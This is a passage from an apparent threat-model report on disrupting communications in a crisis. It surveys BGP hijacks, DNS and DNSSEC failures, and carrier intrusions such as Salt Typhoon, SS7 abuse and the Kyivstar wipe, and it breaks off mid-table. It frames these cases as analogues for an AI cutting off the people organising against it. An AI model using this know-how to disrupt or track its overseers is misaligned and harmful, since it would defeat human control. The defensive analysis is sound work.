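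The August hijack spread much further. Its target was Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor and other software for web hosts. Softaculous kept its servers at Hetzner, a German hosting company, in a /24 that Hetzner normally announced only as part of a /16. On 28 August at 20:57 UTC, a route to that /24 appeared, apparently through a Romanian hosting network, with Hetzner's number forged at the end of the path. Hetzner's record allowed anything from a /16 down to a /24, so validating networks counted the route as valid. Madory found in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) that it spread almost as widely as Hetzner's genuine routes. At its peak it diverted about 72% of 368 vantage points, according to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026). Nobody has established who was responsible, but Madory suggests either that someone had compromised the Romanian network or that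 one of its customers had exploited weak security there.

The attacker also needed a web certificate, which lets a browser or an update program confirm that it has reached the right server. A company that issues certificates has to check that the applicant controls the website, typically by asking the applicant to put a code on the site and then fetching it over the internet. A hijacker who has diverted the site's traffic can intercept that request and supply the code. The issuer here, Let's Encrypt, has long known about this problem, so it checks from five places, enough of which have to agree. This works well when only some networks follow the false route, because some of the five checks will still reach the real server and get a different answer.

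In August the false /24 had no genuine /24 to compete with. Any checking point whose network had accepted the route reached the attacker, whichever continent it was on, and enough of them did so for a certificate to be issued. The certificate covered 26 of the company's website names and appeared in the public logs 33 minutes after the hijack began. Virtualizor installations that checked for an update during the hijack could connect to the attacker's server, accept its valid certificate and receive a malicious package. The update program did not check the package for a developer's signature. That check would have exposed the fraud despite the false route and valid certificate. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет лихорадит*, reports that the company has since added signatures.

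The damage seems to have been limited. Virtualizor thinks the package reached only a handful of servers, though it cannot list them because the requests never reached its logs. Ipregistry notes that one hosting company found altered software on 5 of its 34 Virtualizor machines. The method is more worrying than the damage because it could put a false copy of a ministry's website at the ministry's own address with no browser warning, although it would not decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages.

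Much of this was avoidable. Within days of the attack, Antonis Chariton told a European network operators' mailing list that Let's Encrypt would almost certainly have refused the certificate if Hetzner's record had covered only the /16 (Chariton, 2026). Herdes (2026) agreed that a stricter record would have made the hijack much less effective, leaving the attacker to compete on path length and preference. Everywan (2026) found in the registry's history that Hetzner tightened the record on 2 September. The drawback of a strict record is that operators usually fight such a hijack by announcing the same narrow block themselves, and their announcement is invalid until they sign a new record.

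### Getting in with forged paperwork

A hijacker also needs some network to accept the false announcement and pass it on. In July 2025 someone posed as a small Indonesian internet provider, using forged documents and a domain name similar to the real company's, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them. They then announced addresses belonging to LACNIC, the Latin American registry, in three bursts of about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

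The first sign was that a user's emails were accepted but never delivered. It was late in the evening and the problem looked like a routine fault, so the staff left it until the next day. The registries at first suspected the Indonesian company, which turned out to be a victim as well. After the registries confirmed the fraud with the company, the multinational carrier cut the connection. APNIC blames the carrier's failure to check who its customer was, and recommends calling the contact listed in the registry before connecting anyone.

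A false route can also last much longer if nobody is using the addresses. *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, published by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus on 4 December 2026, describes a network that renamed itself after the Japanese carrier NTT. Since early November it has been announcing about 150,000 dormant addresses, including blocks that belong to Siemens. Spamhaus notified Siemens and two of the networks carrying the routes on 12 November and had received no reply when it published.

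### How long hijacks last

| Incident | How far the false routes spread | How long | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACNIC, July 2025 | A small part of the internet | 40 minutes in all, over four days | An email user |
| Telegram, June 2026 | 1.6% of vantage points, for one block | Over nine hours, with a break | Telegram |
| Softaculous, August 2026 | About 72% of vantage points at the peak | About 22 hours of a 33-hour period | Softaculous |
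| Chinese carriers, June to October 2026 | 13 blocks at first, later as many as 1,294 | Four months, at first in bursts of minutes | A researcher, afterwards |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of vantage points. They measure how many networks accepted a route. The Softaculous hijack affected a large share of the internet's networks, but only when they tried to reach one block of 256 addresses. Because the route was unstable, it diverted only about 28% of the vantage points on average over the 33 hours.

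The hijack took longer to notice than to repair. Hetzner announced the /24 itself only after about 12 hours and repeated complaints from Softaculous, and the diversion then fell to almost nothing within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its route about five hours later, presumably thinking the attack was over, but the hijacker came back that evening and diverted traffic for another ten hours. In an older paper, *ARTEMIS*, Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues warned that verifying and reversing a hijack could take days and proposed automating the work so that it took a minute, but in 2026 the victim was still reporting the problem by hand.

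Subtler hijacks may go unnoticed for months. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes how two networks first falsely claimed to be the source of 13 address blocks belonging to China's three main carriers. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes. From July, the false routes kept the genuine carrier's network number at the end of the path but included a false provider next to it. One snapshot from 1 August contains 1,294 such routes. BGPKIT at first searched only for false sources, so it wrongly concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. The records show which paths networks accepted, but a false path does not by itself mean that anyone lost service.

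### Whether many hijacks at once would be different

Ordinary hijacking appears to be getting harder. Antipov cites figures from the security company Curator, which counted one global hijack and 11 global route leaks in the third quarter of 2026. The number of networks caught hijacking routes fell 38.2% in a year, a drop Curator credits to RPKI. The number caught leaking routes fell only 6.4%.

An attacker who wanted to stop people organising would presumably hijack traffic to many destinations at once. The number of false routes would probably matter less than the number of networks they came from. If they all enter through one small hosting company, its providers can remove them all by disconnecting it. Chariton points out that people will notice when a hijacker takes a whole /16, that the hijacker may be unable to carry all the traffic, and that certificate issuers will wait for routing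 to settle. Limited capacity would not matter to an attacker who only wanted to discard the traffic.

The situation is different if an attacker controls the management systems of several large carriers, a case no hijack on record has tested. Bhatia says in *ASPA*, a Hurricane Electric presentation, that some operators filter the routes their customers announce but very few filter the routes they receive from their own providers. Disconnecting a large carrier would also cut off its customers, which might be what the attacker wanted. The people who reverse hijacks find each other largely by email and messaging, so several victims at once would compete for the same few engineers over channels that might also be misrouted.

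Judging from these cases, an attacker working through small networks could probably make dozens of chosen destinations unreliable for several hours, perhaps a day. Organisations with loose records or none would be worst affected. That is long enough to matter in a crisis where the defenders have only 12 hours to spare. A cabinet that planned to meet over one app might have to find another. Its members could still telephone each other, at least where carriers keep their voice links off the public internet, and they could still reach any service the attacker had not hijacked.

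A false route can affect more people when it targets a destination that many others depend on. Kentik's *BGP hijacking* describes a 2018 case in which hijackers took over addresses belonging to Amazon's DNS service and used them to send visitors of a cryptocurrency site to an impostor. They didn't need to hijack the site's own addresses, because DNS lookups for the site now returned the impostor's address.

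## The domain name system and the few providers behind it

A fault in the DNS can make a service unreachable even when its servers and all the cables leading to them work normally. Each lookup passes through several organisations, and what an attacker could do depends on which of them the attacker controls.

### One lookup, step by step

When someone opens example.de on a laptop at home, the laptop sends the name to a resolver. The laptop normally learns which resolver to use from the router when it joins the Wi-Fi. An attacker who changes the router's resolver setting can give false answers to every device in the home, but not to devices next door.

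The resolver usually belongs to the nurse's internet provider, though some people use a free public one, such as Google's or Cloudflare's. It caches each answer, keeping a copy for a period set by whoever published the record, from seconds to days. If another customer looked up example.de ten minutes ago, the resolver may still have the answer even if every server further up has failed. An attacker in control of the resolver could block chosen names for all the provider's customers, log who looks up what, or send people to impostors. If the resolver simply stops, customers can switch to another, but most people don't know how.

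If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server to find the servers for .de. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which have thirteen names but well over a thousand machines around the world. Knocking out several operators would have little effect, and resolvers can keep the root's answers for up to two days, so the effects of even a complete failure would spread gradually. An attacker could do far more damage by changing the file that all the root servers copy, because that could redirect or erase a whole country's domain ending.

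The .de servers belong to DENIC, the German registry. A registry keeps the list of domains under an ending and records which servers hold the details of each. DENIC's list has about 17.9 million domains, which makes .de the third-largest ending after .com and .cn, according to Murphy (2026), in *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*. An attacker who controlled the list could redirect or delete any of them. The last query goes to the server for example.de, which often belongs to a hosting company with thousands of other customers. The owner manages the domain through a registrar, the company that sold the name and passes changes to the registry. Stealing the owner's password at the registrar may therefore be enough to take over that one domain.

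Duplicate servers protect against the loss of a machine or a building, but not against a wrong record, because every duplicate copies it.

DNSSEC lets a resolver detect forged records. Each level of the hierarchy signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key, and the level above publishes a signed fingerprint of that key. The resolver starts with the root's public key, which comes with its software, and uses it to verify the fingerprint of .de's key, then uses .de's key to verify the fingerprint of example.de's key. If any check fails, the resolver must discard the answer and return an error. In 2025 about 36% of lookups went through resolvers that check signatures, while about 7% of domains were signed, according to figures that CircleID quotes from APNIC's blog.

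A resolver that checks signatures but lacks the current root key can't verify anything. ICANN, which coordinates the root, had changed that key only once before this year (ICANN, 2026). It changed the key again on 11 October. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS, reports that the change went to plan but affected some systems.

### How Germany's domains failed on 5 May 2026

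In April 2026 DENIC put into service a new signing system that holds private keys in three tamper-resistant devices across two data centres. Registries replace these keys from time to time, and DENIC switched to a new one on 5 May. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) explains that a program should have created one key pair and copied it to all three devices. Because of a coding error, it created a different pair on each, and DENIC published only one of the three public keys. All three devices went on signing, so resolvers could verify only about a third of the signatures.

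The system had passed its tests and an outside audit, but the test set-up had only one device, so the error could not appear there. On the night, three monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but nobody acted on their alerts in time.

Only 3.6% of .de domains use DNSSEC, according to ICANN data cited by webhosting.today (2026), but the failure also affected domains that don't. For an unsigned domain, the registry has to supply a signed statement that the domain has no signature, so that a forger can't strip out a domain's signatures and pass it off as unsigned. During the failure, many of these statements had invalid signatures. IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026), an independent log of the failure, lists Amazon's German shop and the news magazine *Der Spiegel* among the affected sites, although neither used DNSSEC. The failure therefore put millions of working websites at risk, but only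 for people whose resolvers checked signatures.

Caching slowed the damage. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) reports that errors at Cloudflare's public resolver jumped at about 19:30 UTC, then climbed for three hours as stored answers expired. The resolver kept using expired answers where possible.

Accounts of the outage give conflicting times, mostly because of confusion over time zones. DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026) puts the start at 21:57 and full recovery at 01:15 without naming a time zone. Both are in German local time, two hours ahead of UTC, but Murphy read both as UTC, and webhosting.today read only the second as UTC, which stretched the outage to six hours. DENIC's status page notice, *DNSSEC disruption affecting .de domains* (2026), confirms the conversion by giving its own time in both zones.

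| Time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19:25 | Earliest logged failure | IANIX |
| About 19:30 | Errors jump at Cloudflare's resolver | Neuteboom and colleagues |
| 19:57 | Start of the outage by the registry's account | DENIC |
| 21:28 | Registry's status notice | DENIC |
| 22:08 | Registry starts sending out correct records | DENIC |
| 22:17 | Cloudflare stops checking .de signatures | Neuteboom and colleagues |
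| 23:15 | Registry reports full recovery | DENIC |

That still leaves half an hour between DENIC's start time and everyone else's. The outside logs are more convincing, since they record particular lookups failing before 19:57. DENIC may have given the time when its staff noticed the failure, but its final report has no timeline, an omission criticized on miek.nl. Most of the disruption lasted a little under three hours, and full recovery took nearly four.

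As an emergency measure, resolver operators can tell a resolver to treat one ending as unsigned, which brings its domains back at once but removes the protection against forgery. Quad9, a non-profit public resolver, did this and later reversed it, according to its notice *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026), timed at 21:02 UTC. Cloudflare waited until 22:17. Neuteboom and colleagues write that operators acted within an hour, which is true of Cloudflare only if the hour is counted from DENIC's notice at 21:28. They say the risk was acceptable partly because the failure had been publicly confirmed, so the two hours before DENIC's notice probably prolonged the outage.

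webhosting.today credits Cloudflare with ending the outage. That goes too far, because DENIC had begun sending out correct records nine minutes earlier, and IANIX, which was running a resolver of its own, also logged its last failure at 22:17.

DNSSEC, a safeguard against forged DNS answers, had blocked people who used it properly from reaching much of Germany's web. DENIC found no sign of an attack, but an attacker who got into a registry's signing system could cause the same kind of outage without forging any records. If resolvers then stopped checking signatures as an emergency measure, an attacker who could also intercept DNS traffic, perhaps through a BGP hijack, could forge answers that those resolvers would normally reject. Murphy counts dozens of top-level domains that have had DNSSEC outages since 2010, and heise online's *DNS problems with .de domains* (2026) mentions a similar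 key fault at Russia's .ru in 2024.

### Dyn, AWS and Facebook

DNSSEC played no part in three other well-known failures. In each, many people depended on one company's DNS records or servers.

Dyn was an American company that ran DNS servers for other businesses. On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded it with traffic from a botnet of hijacked cameras and video recorders. One wave lasted a little over two hours and another a little over one. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit, Spotify and GitHub became unreachable for many users, especially in the eastern United States, although their own servers were working. Sites that also used a second DNS company could stay online. One of the people responsible, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty to an attack intended for Sony's gaming network.

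AWS, Amazon's cloud business, caused its own DNS failure on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that keeps DNS records current for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program lists the machines that the database's name should point to, and three independent copies of a second program apply those lists. One copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one just applied. This left the name with no addresses, and none of the copies could fix it, so engineers had to do so by hand.

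Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The service that manages AWS's physical servers depended on the database and collapsed under the backlog when the database returned. Servers already running kept working, but customers struggled for hours to start new ones. People ringing call centres that ran on AWS heard busy tones or silence. The outage reached most services in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region, and briefly stopped some customers elsewhere from signing in.

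Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went down worldwide for about six hours on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command disconnected the company's data centres from its backbone. Facebook's DNS servers, which were at smaller sites, were designed to withdraw their BGP routes when they could no longer reach a data centre. They did so, and the rest of the internet could not reach them even though they were still running.

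Facebook's engineers then discovered that many of their repair tools depended on the same DNS. By the company's account, its out-of-band access also failed. It had to send people to the data centres, where security measures meant to keep intruders out of the buildings and machines also slowed its own staff. Facebook caused these problems by accident, but an attacker with management access would want the same effect.

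### Hijacking names to spy

Spies generally want the DNS to keep working. In 2019 Cisco's researchers described a state-backed campaign, which they named Sea Turtle, against at least 40 organisations in 13 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. The targets included foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. The hijackers broke into registrars, registries and other DNS companies and changed the records that list a target's servers. This sent visitors to an impostor site, which captured their passwords and then forwarded the visitors to the real one. Some changes lasted only minutes. In January 2019, as evidence of such tampering accumulated, the US government gave its civilian agencies ten working days to audit their DNS records.

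More recent campaigns have targeted the user's end of the lookup. In April 2026 the FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026), an alert issued with agencies from 15 other countries, warned that Russian military intelligence had been changing the DNS settings of home and small-office routers since at least 2024. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites a count of more than 18,000 internet addresses involved, in at least 120 countries. The UK NCSC's alert, *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), says that the spies' servers answered most lookups correctly and gave false answers only for names of interest, often email logins, so most owners had no reason for suspicion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI got court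 permission to reset the American routers remotely.

An impostor who controls only the victim's router can't get a valid certificate, because the company that issues certificates does its own lookups without using that router. The FBI says the spies could read encrypted traffic only if the user clicked past a certificate warning. An impostor who plants a false record at the registrar or registry deceives everyone, including the certificate company, and can get a valid certificate. The hijacker of Softaculous also got one, by diverting routes.

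Researchers at ReliaQuest found similar tampering with Wi-Fi equipment in hotels and conference venues in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The campaign was still going on when Palmer reported it in July in *Hotel Wi-Fi Routers Compromised to Steal Corporate Login Credentials* (2026). The researchers noted that the campaign's methods resembled those of the Russian spies. In June, China's national emergency response team identified a much larger operation, which sent home users to gambling, pornography and phishing pages and at its peak affected more than 700,000 internet addresses a day, according to IntelFusions' *Router DNS hijacks hit up to 700,000 Chinese IPs a day* (2026). Nobody seems to have used routers on that scale to stop people communicating, though the same setting would allow it.

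### What could fail at once, and for how long

| Where the failure began | How far it reached | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| DNS hosting company (Dyn, 2016) | Many large sites, mainly for American users | Just over two hours, then just over one |
| One company's backbone (Facebook, 2021) | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide | About six hours |
| Cloud provider (AWS, 2025) | Most AWS services in one region | 2.6 hours for DNS, 14.5 in all |
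| Registry (DENIC, 2026) | Up to 17.9 million domains, for users of resolvers that check signatures | Nearly three hours, nearly four to full recovery |
| Home routers (Russian spies) | Thousands of routers, selected users | Since at least 2024, until agencies intervened in April 2026 |

An attack on the DNS root could disrupt the most domains, but the attacker would have to corrupt the root's contents or its key, because switching off machines achieves little. A large registry looks like the more practical target. An outage there can affect millions of domains within hours, and .com is several times the size of .de. An outage at a big cloud provider affects fewer domains but can last longer, because restoring the provider's DNS doesn't clear the backlog that built up during the outage.

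These repair times come from operators who kept control of their systems or regained it within hours. An attacker who held a registry's signing keys and had locked out its staff could keep publishing bad records, or false ones with valid signatures, and turning off signature checks would not stop this. Resolver operators might have to use old copies of the registry's list, or ICANN might have to help move the domain ending to new servers. No large country's domain ending has gone through such a recovery, which could plausibly take days.

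A government that could wait 12 hours could probably cope with a failure like Germany's, which lasted about three hours and did not affect services outside .de. The engineers making the repairs may be more exposed, because they rely on domain names too. DENIC's website and status page had .de addresses, and many people whose resolvers checked signatures would have had trouble opening them. Cloudflare's staff used a chat room run by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, to tell other operators what they were doing. Its address ends in .net, so the failure did not affect it.

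## Carriers' management systems, vendor access and wiretap systems

A carrier's equipment accepts whatever its management systems send, so an intruder inside the carrier doesn't face the kind of check that lets other networks reject a false route or a resolver reject a forged DNS record. A large carrier may have tens of thousands of routers and masts, but its staff run them through a few controllers, databases and administrator accounts. Suppliers and police often have their own connections.

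### How a few systems run a whole carrier

Routers usually work out their own routes, but in a software-defined network a central program called a controller computes routes for many devices and sends each one its forwarding rules. An engineer can move traffic off a congested link by changing one setting, and the controller then rewrites the rules on several hundred devices. An intruder with the same access could make all of them discard traffic. Crashing the controller would do less harm, since the devices generally keep using the last rules they received.

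Carriers have also been replacing the specialised machines in their core networks with software on ordinary servers. This makes the core cheaper and easier to expand, but it also lets anyone who administers those servers delete a voice platform remotely.

One administrator account can be as powerful as a controller. Carriers sometimes give a single account access to a great many devices so that engineers on a night shift can reach any router that fails. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said in December 2024 that Chinese intruders had taken over one account with access to more than 100,000 routers.

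Equipment makers commonly connect to carriers' networks to diagnose faults and install updates, and some run whole networks under contract. A break-in at one supplier could therefore give attackers access to several carriers' networks. DSIT's code of practice tells UK carriers to make sure that a supplier serving several carriers keeps its access to each one separate.

The subscriber database holds a record for each SIM card, including its secret key and roughly where the phone is. A phone can't join the network until the core has checked that record, so deleting the database cuts off every customer even though the masts still work. Carriers keep duplicates, but a deletion can be copied to those too. South Korean investigators found that intruders had got into the carrier SK Telecom in 2021 and copied SIM data for nearly 27 million subscriptions. Service kept running, but the company had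 to offer all its customers new SIM cards after it noticed the breach in April 2025.

The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires American carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps through lawful-intercept systems. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used this kind of equipment at Vodafone Greece, secretly switching on the wiretap functions in its telephone exchanges and listening to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not yet bought the software for managing wiretaps, so its staff had no screen that would have shown the taps.

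### SS7 and the trust between carriers

Some attacks on a carrier's customers don't require breaking into the carrier. Carriers use a set of messages called SS7 (Signalling System 7), designed in the 1970s and 1980s, to set up calls, deliver texts and keep track of phones abroad. When a British customer lands in Spain, the Spanish carrier tells the British one that the phone is now on its network, and the British carrier sends calls and texts there. The designers expected only a few trusted phone companies to use the system, so they included no reliable way to check whether a sender had good reason for its message. Many more companies now have access, and some resell it.

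Somebody with SS7 access can send similar messages about a phone that has never left Leeds. In comments to the American regulator, the privacy group EPIC (2024) says this access can be used to find a phone's location, disrupt its service, intercept or block its texts, and redirect or listen to its calls. Carriers can filter out many suspicious messages, such as a location request from a foreign network the phone has never visited. SS7 would be poorly suited to causing a national communications blackout, but it could help an attacker track or cut off the few hundred people who would lead a response.

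CTIA, the American mobile industry's trade group, says the 4G and 5G networks people use every day don't use SS7. But EPIC points out that phones on upgraded networks may still fall back to it for calls and texts. 4G networks also use a newer protocol, Diameter, which has its own weaknesses. According to 404 Media, CTIA said that four American carriers had detected no location tracking through SS7 or Diameter inside the country since 2018. But Kevin Briggs, then a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reported recent attacks. Both statements may be true, since carriers can only count attacks they detect.

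Briggs had helped commission a 111-page report on these weaknesses. CISA received it in June 2022 and withheld it for four years. EPIC sued for the report and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) quotes the report's finding that American networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". Briggs said superiors had blocked publication because they feared it would damage relations with the phone industry. CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report gave too little evidence to verify its technical claims. Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025) reports that a CISA spokeswoman had earlier said the report was based on vulnerabilities from the mid-1990s.

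Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon break-ins. That is hard to know. A former official told Bloomberg that the intruders used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and a second one said the intruders had not used it to get into the carriers. Standards might still have helped if they had been broad enough to cover routers and passwords. Salt Typhoon also relied on old flaws, so the age of the flaws covered in the report is no reason to dismiss it.

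### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that American officials say works for the Chinese state, which China denies. The group had been breaking into networks worldwide since at least 2021, according to an advisory from CISA and its partners that Doyle (2025) summarises. The public learned of the American break-ins in September 2024. Cisco's security researchers reported that in one case the hackers had kept their access for more than three years.

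The Salt Typhoon hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the US telecommunications regulator. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that carriers had failed for seven years to install an available security patch on some routers, and that some passwords were weak.

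Once inside, the intruders concentrated on large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers to their customers. CISA (2025) warns that carriers often see little of what happens on these machines. The intruders changed the routers' settings and sometimes their firmware, the software built into the equipment, to avoid detection and keep their access. They also used trusted connections between networks to move from one to the next.

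Counts of victims vary because they cover different things. The FCC reports at least eight American communications companies, while later accounts usually give nine, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also names the satellite company Viasat and the internet providers Charter and Windstream. The FBI's figure of at least 200 American companies, cited in it-daily's *Fast and Effective*, includes businesses that are not carriers. FBI official Michael Machtinger estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). Canadian officials warned of similar methods being used on telecommunications devices in Canada in early 2025.

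The intruders took records of who had called whom, and when, for a very large number of people. They took the content of calls or texts from far fewer, probably under 100 by Neuberger's estimate in 2024. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Cantwell says the operation let China track millions of Americans in real time and record calls at will, but the intruders are not known to have used their access that extensively.

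The intruders also copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. A list of tapped numbers could reveal which foreign agents the FBI had discovered. The intruders seem to have reached this information after getting in through routers and stolen logins, although Cantwell describes the wiretap systems as an open door for Chinese intelligence. An attacker could similarly learn whom the people organising against it were watching and whom they had called.

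T-Mobile was less badly affected. Its security staff searched for intruders for months before they noticed odd activity on an internal system and traced it to another carrier's router, according to eSecurity Planet's *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*. One night in November 2024, security chief Jeff Simon and three colleagues drove to a data centre in Washington state and cut the network cable with scissors. PhoneArena (2026) reports that the intruders had reached some routing equipment at the edge of the network but not the core or customers' data. Engineers later restarted the compromised router in isolation but learned little about the intruders, who had left long before.

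T-Mobile says the attackers impersonated a trusted router at the edge of its network, using a link from an outside supplier of fixed-line connections. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon mientras los intentos de intrusión* (2026) notes that the company gives too little detail for anyone else to verify how far they got. Even an intruder who can change every setting on a router can lose it to somebody with scissors, but that person has to find the right building, be able to get in and know which cable to cut.

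### Whether the intruders are gone

AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that they had contained the intrusion. In June 2025 Cantwell asked both companies for documents that would prove it, and by December she had received none. That month Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that some government agencies thought the intruders were out but had not shown him evidence. He believed they were still inside, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).

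Machtinger said in February 2026 that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing". He was talking about the group and Chinese intelligence in general, so the remark does not show that any particular carrier still had intruders in its network. He also said that the companies that worked with the government early had been the most successful at limiting the damage.

It is hard to prove that a network is clean. A malicious setting may look like thousands of legitimate ones, and altered firmware can survive an ordinary clean-up. An intruder who has stolen valid logins can also return without using the original flaw. A lack of visible activity is weak evidence that the intruders have gone, since a group that wanted access for a future war would have reason to stay quiet. Outside inspectors could narrow the disagreement by checking the routers and publishing at least a summary, but the carriers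 have not given even a summary to the senators.

### Chinese carriers' equipment in American data centres

The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (August 2026) concerns a more open form of remote access. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked three Chinese state-owned carriers' licences to sell phone and similar services in the United States, but it did not make them remove their equipment. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup* reports that China Telecom's American subsidiary still had equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, China Mobile's listed 39 network sites in 27 buildings, and China Unicom's used about ten data centres.

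Staff in China and Hong Kong did much of the work of running these networks. China Telecom's American subsidiary kept no traffic-flow logs of its own, and its customers reported faults to a call centre in Shanghai. A witness from China Mobile's subsidiary told the committee that the subsidiary had no network engineers. The parent companies therefore had a great deal of control over their own routers in America, though not over AT&T's or Verizon's. The parents could use their routers to announce false routes or copy passing traffic, but switching them off would not cut off another carrier's phones.

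The committee also looked for a link to Salt Typhoon. Over four days in September 2024, it checked routes to 58 blocks of addresses that contained the hackers' servers, and China Mobile's international network appeared on the paths at least 192 times. Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, objected that this did not show a causal connection. The objection has some force, because a very large carrier appears on the routes to many servers, and the number means little without a comparison with other carriers. The committee did not allege that the Chinese carriers' staff had known of the campaign or taken part.

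It calls on Congress to give regulators the power to remove the equipment, and to pay for replacements. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, considers a wider replacement programme economically unrealistic. Under an existing programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, carriers had certified completion for 53 of the 126 highest-priority applications by June 2026, which suggests that a wider programme would at least be slow.

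### The argument over American carrier rules

In January 2025, four days before Joe Biden left office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed requiring carriers to confirm every year that they had a security plan. Under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 in November 2025 to withdraw both.

The majority argued that CALEA requires carriers to make lawful wiretaps possible in a certain part of the network, and that the earlier FCC had stretched the law to cover how carriers manage everything else. They also thought the ruling was ineffective because it did not address the specific threats. By then carriers had voluntarily agreed to patch old equipment faster, review who had access, close unnecessary outbound connections and search harder for intruders. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding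 Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), three trade groups welcomed the vote, saying companies needed the agility to respond to complex threats.

Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, dissented. CALEA requires carriers to ensure that nobody can activate an interception on their premises without lawful authority, and she read this as a duty to keep intruders out. She argued that Salt Typhoon would not have happened if voluntary cooperation were enough. She had proposed improving the rules through public consultation, but her colleagues declined. Debra Jordan, who used to run the FCC's public safety bureau, told senators that carriers needed a structured security plan and somebody to verify it.

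Courts would have to decide whether CALEA stretches that far. Gomez has the better case on the practical question, because the FCC's order attributes the break-ins to known flaws that the carriers could have fixed. The vote also removed some legal pressure. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the January ruling had suggested that carriers could be breaking the law if they failed to adopt certain security practices. The annual confirmation, however, was only a proposal, which the FCC never published in the Federal Register. With or without the ruling, no regulator regularly inspected American carriers' management systems. In the UK, Ofcom has legal powers to do so.

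### Kyivstar

Unlike Salt Typhoon, the intruders who attacked Kyivstar on 12 December 2023 cut off phone service. Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile carrier, had about 24 million mobile customers and more than a million home internet customers. Ukraine's security service blames Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

Illia Vitiuk, then the security service's head of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the hackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had probably gained full access in November. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers, which Vitiuk said "completely destroyed the core" of the carrier. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said they had used a compromised employee account. Kyivstar could not stop them remotely, so it physically shut down its network to limit their access, which also completed the outage.

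Customers lost calls, texts and mobile data. Air-raid sirens in the city of Sumy and in more than 75 settlements around Kyiv relied on the network and stopped working properly, at a time when Russia was regularly firing missiles at both regions. Some card terminals and cash machines failed. Ukraine had set up emergency roaming between its carriers in 2022, but it helped little at first because a rival carrier has to check a visiting phone with the home carrier's core network. People queued to buy SIM cards from Vodafone and Lifecell instead.

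Voice calls began to return on the evening of 13 December, and Kyivstar announced on 20 December that it had restored all its services. The government and army kept functioning. Vitiuk said the attack had little effect on the military, which used other means of communication.

This is the closest real case to an AI wiping a carrier, and it supports the view that such disruption is wide but short. A day and a half without calls could still be decisive when defenders have 12 hours to spare, though only for people who couldn't use another carrier or communicate some other way. Recovery might also be slower in a country without Ukraine's nearly two years of practice at repairing networks under fire. Ukrainians queued for other carriers' SIM cards, which wouldn't have helped if those carriers had failed at the same time.

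### Whether access for spying is enough for a shutdown

Vitiuk thought the Kyivstar intruders could have located phones and intercepted texts before they wiped anything. Kyivstar said it had found no leak of customers' data. Access that allows destruction usually allows spying too, but whether an intruder who can spy can also cause destruction depends on which system they control.

| What the intruder controls | Use for spying | Use for a shutdown |
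|---|---|---|
| SS7 access | Locations, texts and some calls of chosen people | Can cut off chosen phones |
| Lawful-intercept system | Calls of chosen people, and the police's list of targets | Little |
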